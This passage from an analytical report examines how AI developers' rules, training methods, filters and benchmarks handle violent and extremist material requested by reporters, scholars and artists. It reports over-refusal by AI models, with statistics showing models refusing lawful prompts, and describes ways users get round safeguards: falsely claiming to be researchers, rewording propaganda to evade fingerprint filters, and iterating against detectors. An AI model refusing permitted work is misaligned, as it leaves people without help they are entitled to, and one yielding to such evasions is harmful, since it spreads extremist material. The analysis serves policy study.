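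All three would have to guard their accounts more carefully, because an account with fewer restrictions is more valuable to a thief. OpenAI's physical security keys protect well against someone who steals a password from another country, but they are less suited to an exile whose bag the police seize at a border. A user who loses their keys can start recovery with a saved code, but then has to wait 48 hours. A user who has also lost the code may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the recovery rules.

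Appeals would be weak if the new scheme copied the existing ones. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or say which check the applicant failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps someone who sent the wrong document but also gives an impostor more attempts. It has a form for appealing bans and, according to an email it sent to a security customer (Anthropic, 2026), another for reporting wrongly blocked requests. In each case, the company that made the decision also hears the complaint. The exile with the false conviction would need to know the reason for a rejection to answer it, and would probably want someone outside the company to review it.

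### Certifying a newsroom or a tool

An AI company could avoid some of these problems by approving an institution and letting it choose the users. A newspaper already knows who its reporters are and can end access for anyone who leaves. A university could do the same for its terrorism scholars, with its ethics board reviewing the riskier projects. The AI company would then have far fewer identities to check.

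The institution would take on obligations in return. OpenAI's biology scheme requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, name someone responsible for threats from insiders, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms. A large university can meet these obligations, but a magazine with four employees might decide not to risk signing. The exile would still need an institution to take responsibility for them, so institutional approval helps freelancers only if press-freedom groups or publishers do this for people who aren't on their staff.

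Another approach is to certify a tool. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. A malicious user who can receive only one kind of output, such as a repair for a software flaw, has much less to misuse. The company therefore lets approved security products run Mythos in the background, but customers cannot prompt it.

The same idea would suit the scholar with interviews from a mass shooting. A tool for coding transcripts by theme could return only labels from a fixed list, such as "guilt" or "anger at the police", and the line numbers where each theme appears. Its maker could explain this purpose to the model in a system prompt. No user could get attack instructions from the tool, so the maker would have little reason to check users' identities. The interviews would still need protection from unnecessary storage and review.

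Even limited outputs can be misused. An extremist could run a recruitment post through a propaganda detector and keep changing a few words until it is no longer flagged. The detector's maker might therefore have to limit the number of attempts or restrict access to approved institutions, even though a label contains no dangerous information by itself.

Anthropic's security programme also allows a managed service, in which a firm's staff use the model and customers see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Under this arrangement, a forensic laboratory with approved access could assess the suspect's bomb manual for the reporter and send back only a short verdict. The reporter would have to trust the laboratory's judgement, as reporters already do with other forensic evidence.

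This approach suits fiction poorly because a novelist needs open-ended prose and has to be able to redirect the model when a scene goes wrong. A tool that returned only approved kinds of scene would again block scenes the novelist needs. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for security products that let customers prompt the model freely, and a writing app would also have to let them do that.

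## Rules and training methods for judging context

Most reporters, scholars and novelists will never go through a verification scheme, so the help they get depends on how well a model judges an ordinary request. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, then use training, instructions and filters to get the models to follow them.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as based on five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an older version and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The October 2025 version, which covers violent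 material in detail, is therefore probably still a fair guide, though OpenAI may have changed individual clauses.

In that version, OpenAI (2025) treated gore and extremism differently. Models should not produce extreme gore "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. The exception covers a novelist's massacre scene and an illustrator's battlefield. The extremism rule prohibits content that praises, endorses or aids a violent extremist agenda. It allows factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news, history and education, but doesn't mention art. A convincing speech by a fictional recruiter could be allowed or prohibited, depending on whether the model treats a character's praise for a cause as the model's own.

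OpenAI's examples are clearer about non-fiction. If a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful, the model should quote one short line, label it as propaganda and explain it. Quoting the line without that context breaks the rule. If a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State, the model should not write it, even with a disclaimer, but it can describe how such pamphlets work.

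Under a separate rule, models should agree to translate, summarise, classify or correct the grammar of text that the user supplies, even if they would normally refuse to write it. They must not add new prohibited material or correct dangerous instructions. A reporter could therefore get a summary of a suspect's bomb-making manual, but not a list of its mistakes. The user has to include the text, because the rule doesn't let a model fetch prohibited material from a link or a title.

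OpenAI reasons that users gain little from a transformed version of something they already have, and that many other tools can translate or check spelling. This is convincing for a summary or a set of labels, but less so for translated propaganda, which can reach people who couldn't read the original.

OpenAI also tells models to assume good intentions and never to ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. Scholars therefore shouldn't have to justify an ordinary question. Explaining their purpose gains them little, because the rules on restricted and sensitive material have no "good cause" exception. Admitting harmful intent does change the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who says they want to know how much explosive to buy.

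Anthropic relies less on specific rules and trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts this document with the Model Spec because it emphasises character and virtue over rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million is malicious, and grant others even if most senders are malicious. This resembles the threshold calculation described earlier. When asked for a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against possible misuse. Evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medicines, but Claude should remember that people sometimes pose as doctors.

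Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, prohibits inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar ban, but says Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Those exceptions suit reporters, scholars and artists better than OpenAI's extremism rule does, but Google decides when to make them, so a screenwriter can't count on one.

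### Whether models follow the rules

Models often fall short of their developers' written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), an outside test of whether models follow their developers' published rules, also found significant gaps.

The rules can be too vague to follow. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), a report from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, scored eight models and their developers on 27 questions about free expression. It judged the developers' policies on hate speech and disinformation against international human rights law, which requires restrictions to be clear, necessary and proportionate. It also tested each model with 64 lawful but controversial prompts.

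| Model | Overall score | Written policies (out of 16) | Test prompts (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 65.2% | 11 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 | 57.9% | 3 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 4 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.9% | 2 | 8.5 |

Policy scores were a poor guide to what the models did, so a newsroom that chose a product by its written policies could easily choose badly. Claude's developer had the second-best written policies, but Claude answered fewer of the prompts than any model except Qwen. Mistral's policies scored only 4, yet its model answered almost every prompt.

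Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found fewer refusals than in a similar exercise in 2024. All the models except DeepSeek's wrote abstract arguments more readily than social media posts on the same subject. The prompts were about subjects such as reproductive rights, colonial history and democratic legitimacy, so the results don't show how the models would handle a massacre scene or a terrorist's letter. All eight models are also out of date.

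### Training on the answer instead of the user's intent

Safety training used to concentrate on the request. A model learned to judge whether the user seemed malicious, then either complied or refused. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During training, the model writes an answer, and graders score it for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product of the two scores:

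reward = safety × helpfulness

During training, a dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets very little. The model therefore learns to write the most useful answer that the safety policy permits.

Suppose a reporter asks how an attacker got past security at a stadium. A reply that others could follow to do the same might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that describes the understaffed gates and ignored warnings, but gives no method to copy, might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. This last reply gives the reporter most of the story, and the model doesn't have to determine whether the reporter is genuine.

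OpenAI reported that, compared with refusal training, safe completions made models more helpful, improved safety on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. The company ran these comparisons itself and focused mainly on fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer is often safe but a detailed one is not. The results are therefore weaker evidence about fiction and propaganda, where the danger may lie in the style.

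The method can also produce incomplete answers. In the Model Spec's example of a request for bomb-making steps, the response opens with a statement of what it won't include, so users know it is incomplete.

### Giving the model a fuller policy

Developers can also train a model to reason about the rules before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes models that learn the text of the safety policy, then recall and reason through the relevant parts for each request. A business can do something similar without training by giving a model the written policy along with the material it has to judge.

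In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a policy a model needs to be given. They had models moderate 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under different versions of the instructions. The shortest version, at 242 words, contained only the names and descriptions of the forbidden categories. Longer versions added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules with their exceptions, or both, for a total of about 3,000 words.

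With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised the models' F<sub>1</sub> scores by up to 25%. The F<sub>1</sub> score combines the share of harmful posts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Some false alarms evidently come from instructions that are too short. The description "graphic violence", for example, omits the policy's exemption for news.

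The human reviewers considered only 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts harmful. The best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about two-thirds of these, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Because harmful posts were so rare, it wrongly flagged only about 15 of the 973 acceptable posts. GPT-5.6 caught 58% of the harmful posts, and 69% of its flags were wrong. No model flagged any of 1,000 other posts, all from verified organisations, including news media. That is encouraging for newsrooms, though most of those posts presumably contained nothing graphic.

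A longer policy helps only if the model uses it. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions, Gemma 4, an open-weight model, cited only half of the 177 rules. In some cases, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness and flagged a post, while another model, Qwen 3.5, cited an exception and allowed it. A model could fail to apply an exception for journalism or satire in the same way.

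Specialised filters may be unable to use the extra text. Llama Guard scored only 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy. A company that wants to exempt war reporting may therefore need a general model as its filter. A general model costs more to run, although the longer policy adds little to the cost. Gemma judged about 49 posts with text and pictures a minute using the full policy, and 61 using the short descriptions.

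### Context in a system prompt or a picture

A developer can use a system prompt to tell a model what a product is for. A newspaper might explain in the system prompt for its document tool that users upload court files and witness statements, which often describe killings. This is better evidence than a user's claim, because users can't rewrite the system prompt and the newspaper could lose its account for misuse. It isn't proof, since someone could open a developer account and write a false system prompt. The model may also refuse despite the explanation. In the gun violence study, most prompts gave the model the role of an anthropologist, and it still refused many passages.

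A system prompt can't override some rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave each rule a level that determines who can override it. The extremism rule is at the highest level, so neither a business nor a user can loosen it. The gore rule is one level lower, and only OpenAI can loosen it. Users can override the rule against gratuitous abuse, which is useful to comedians. In OpenAI's example, the model roasts a short, balding professor who asks for it. A comedian still can't get slurs against a protected group.

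Rules for image models can include context. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for open image models that lets an administrator forbid a combination of object, action and style. One rule stopped a model from showing Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but still allowed ordinary pictures of the actor. To apply a rule, the system has the model generate the forbidden pictures and trains a copy of the model to make more of them. It then calculates how this training changed the copy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

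In a test with 32 users, *Moderator* stopped 65% from making a forbidden picture within 15 attempts. The others needed several times as many attempts as they would have without it. Fourteen people acting as administrators needed about 2.3 tries on average to write a policy that passed the tests. Providers therefore have a practical alternative to blocking every picture with blood in it. They could, for example, forbid pictures of a living politician being shot but allow battle paintings.

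Wang and colleagues first tried rules with an "unless" clause, such as forbidding visible organs in pictures of corpses unless the setting is medical. They dropped the clause, partly because the exceptions made rules conflict. Rules about a picture's content also don't account for its purpose, since a painting made to mourn a massacre may show the same bodies in the same street as one made to celebrate it.

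### Settings and warnings

After working with queer artists, researchers proposed an opt-in setting that would let users loosen the moderation of sex and violence. This suits pictures that could upset only the person who asked for them. Programmers already have some control of this kind through Google's Gemini API, which has let them adjust the blocking thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Ordinary users of a chat app have no such control unless the company adds it, and OpenAI has shelved its planned adult mode.

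Settings can include options between showing an image unaltered and blocking it. Wang and colleagues note that social media platforms tend to allow nude pictures if the publisher obscures part of the image with a mosaic. In China, publishers can show a bloody picture if they turn the blood black or green. A history magazine would probably prefer a blurred photograph that readers can choose to reveal.

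Models use warnings heavily when discussing restricted books. A warning gives readers a chance to turn away, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing what follows. It therefore suits a description of a mass grave but does almost nothing to limit the harm from a recruitment pamphlet.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

An over-refusal test needs a set of harmless requests and a way to recognise refusals. The basic score is the share of those requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually report it alongside the share of harmful requests the model answers, because a model that answered everything would have a perfect over-refusal score.

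Early tests focused on alarming words. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts that look similar. Some of the safe prompts ask about violence in history or video games, but they are single short questions, and current models handle most of them correctly.

*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) used language models to produce about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, with a harder set of about 1,000. It found that models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Its main advantage was its size, but prompts written by a model to sound suspicious may not resemble the questions reporters ask.

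A later benchmark, *CASE-Bench* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), attaches a description of the situation to each request, so the same question can be acceptable in one setting and harmful in another. People's judgements changed significantly with the setting. Models' judgements often differed from people's, and commercial models in particular tended to refuse requests in settings that people considered safe. The benchmark is much closer to the problem professionals face, though a sentence about the setting still gives a model far less context than an interview transcript or a half-written novel would.

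Developers also publish their own refusal rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and these can be far lower than outside figures. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4 reported that the model refused well below 1% of harmless requests, while the same model failed to respond to about 27% of the prompts in the Future of Free Speech test. Both figures can be correct because the tests used different requests.

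A low average refusal rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 harmless requests, 100 of them about atrocities, and the model refuses 20 of those 100 and nothing else. The published rate would be 0.2%, but the model would refuse one in five of a war historian's requests about atrocities. Separate scores for fiction, research and reporting would reveal this.

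No over-refusal benchmark appears to be built from the real tasks of journalists, scholars of violence or artists. *XSTest* and *OR-Bench* also score mainly whether a model refuses, so they are poorly suited to evaluating safe completions. A model could answer every request about a massacre but leave out the killings, and a test that counted only refusals would not detect the omission. A better test would give the model a full document, ask for a summary or a set of codes, and have a specialist check what is missing. The specialist's time would make this test expensive.

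### One manifesto, three requests

Suppose a man kills several people in a market and leaves a 40-page manifesto. Most of it is grievances and calls for violence, but two pages describe how he prepared. A reporter pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a 300-word summary for a news story. A criminologist asks the chatbot to label each paragraph with a code from a fixed list, such as "grievance" or "call to action". A screenwriter uploads it and asks for a similar manifesto for a character in a film.

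| Method | Summary for a news story | Codes for a study | Manifesto for a film character |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 rules | Allow it | Allow it | Unclear, since the extremism rule has no exception for art |
| Safe completions | Favour a full account of motives and a general one of the preparations | Favour complete coding | Favour a less dangerous version, if the graders can recognise one |
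| Reasoning over a policy | Works if the policy exempts reporting | Works if the policy exempts analysis | Depends on how the policy treats fiction |
| System prompt | Can explain that the tool serves a newsroom | Can restrict replies to the codes | Can explain the film, but can't override the extremism rule |
| Context-aware filter | Should pass a factual summary | Should pass the manifesto as material for analysis | Needs the surrounding script to judge the text |
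| User-set control | Deals with distress | Deals with distress | Doesn't protect anyone else |
| Warning | Does no harm | Could break the fixed format | Disappears when someone copies the text |

Under most of these methods, a model should help the reporter and the criminologist. The criminologist's case is the easiest, because a list of codes contains neither propaganda nor instructions. The greatest risk is that a crude filter blocks the manifesto before it reaches the model, since good training then makes no difference.

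Summarizing the two pages on preparation raises a problem. OpenAI's rule on supplied text is based only on what the user already has. The reporter has the whole manifesto but the newspaper's readers don't, so a faithful summary could pass the attacker's methods on to them. A safe completion would be better. It could mention that the attacker planned for months and bought his equipment legally, without explaining what he bought or how he used it. The model should tell the reporter that it has kept this part general.

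The film manifesto is the difficult request, because the qualities the screenwriter wants may also make the text dangerous. The model could answer the stadium question by removing the method and keeping the story, but a manifesto has to be persuasive to serve its purpose. A grader who rewards a convincing manifesto for helpfulness may have to mark it down for safety, and a model trained on the product of the two scores might learn to write one too weak for the film.

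The result would be usable propaganda if it named a real movement, repeated grievances that real people hold, addressed the reader directly and made sense without the film. A screenwriter rarely needs all of that. The camera may show a page for two seconds, so the film needs a striking heading, a few legible lines and some handwriting in the margin. A detective might read one paragraph aloud and stumble over a name. As with the recruiter's speech, the model can tie these fragments to the plot and attribute them to an invented movement.

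A film about a real attacker can't use an invented cause. The screenwriter could instead ask the model to choose three short passages from the attacker's manifesto and explain what each reveals about him. OpenAI's rule on supplied text would probably allow this, and the model wouldn't create any new propaganda. The screenwriter would have to decide whether to give the killer's words a larger audience, as editors do when they consider quoting such documents.

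### When the context is false

Anyone can paste in a manifesto and claim to be a reporter. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models complied much more often with users who claimed to be researchers than with users who said they wanted to cause harm. If whether a model refuses depends mainly on such statements, a malicious user can avoid a refusal by lying about their purpose.

A model can protect against false claims by giving an answer that is safe even if the user is lying. Someone who pretends to be a reporter and asks for a summary of a document gets a shorter, vaguer version of what they already have. Similarly, in OpenAI's shoplifting example, a model should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. A thief could pretend to own a shop, but OpenAI accepts this risk because withholding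 everything with a possible bad use would be impractical.

OpenAI's rules are stricter where a user could defeat them completely by lying. Its models should not write political messages tailored to a particular person, even if a user describes himself and asks the model to change his own mind. If they did, anyone could get such a message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The user can still get general arguments for the candidate he opposes. The same reasoning supports giving a user who says he is a screenwriter fragments of a manifesto instead of a complete one.

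Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what a user wants. A novelist who has worked on the same manuscript for six months has left plenty of such evidence, and a long record may be harder to fake than a single claim. But a patient extremist could also upload a manuscript, and an honest novelist may have switched memory off or opened an account that morning. A record is therefore more useful for working out what kind of scene the novelist wants than for deciding whether to trust them with something dangerous.

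Limits on operational detail can hinder honest specialists. OpenAI's ban on detailed harmful instructions has no exception for historical questions, so a historian who asks whether the recipe in a nineteenth-century anarchist pamphlet would have worked faces the same limit as the reporter with the bomb-making manual. The historian would probably have to ask a chemist.

The approach also leaves a gap for propaganda, which can do harm without any operational detail. OpenAI's rule on supplied text covers paraphrasing, so an extremist could ask for a fresh version of an old manifesto. The user already has the original, as OpenAI assumes, but a reworded copy may get past systems that recognise known terrorist material by its digital fingerprint. A developer could close much of this gap by refusing to rewrite a whole piece of violent propaganda in the same persuasive voice. It could still allow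 summaries, codes and short paraphrases, so the reporter and the criminologist would lose nothing.
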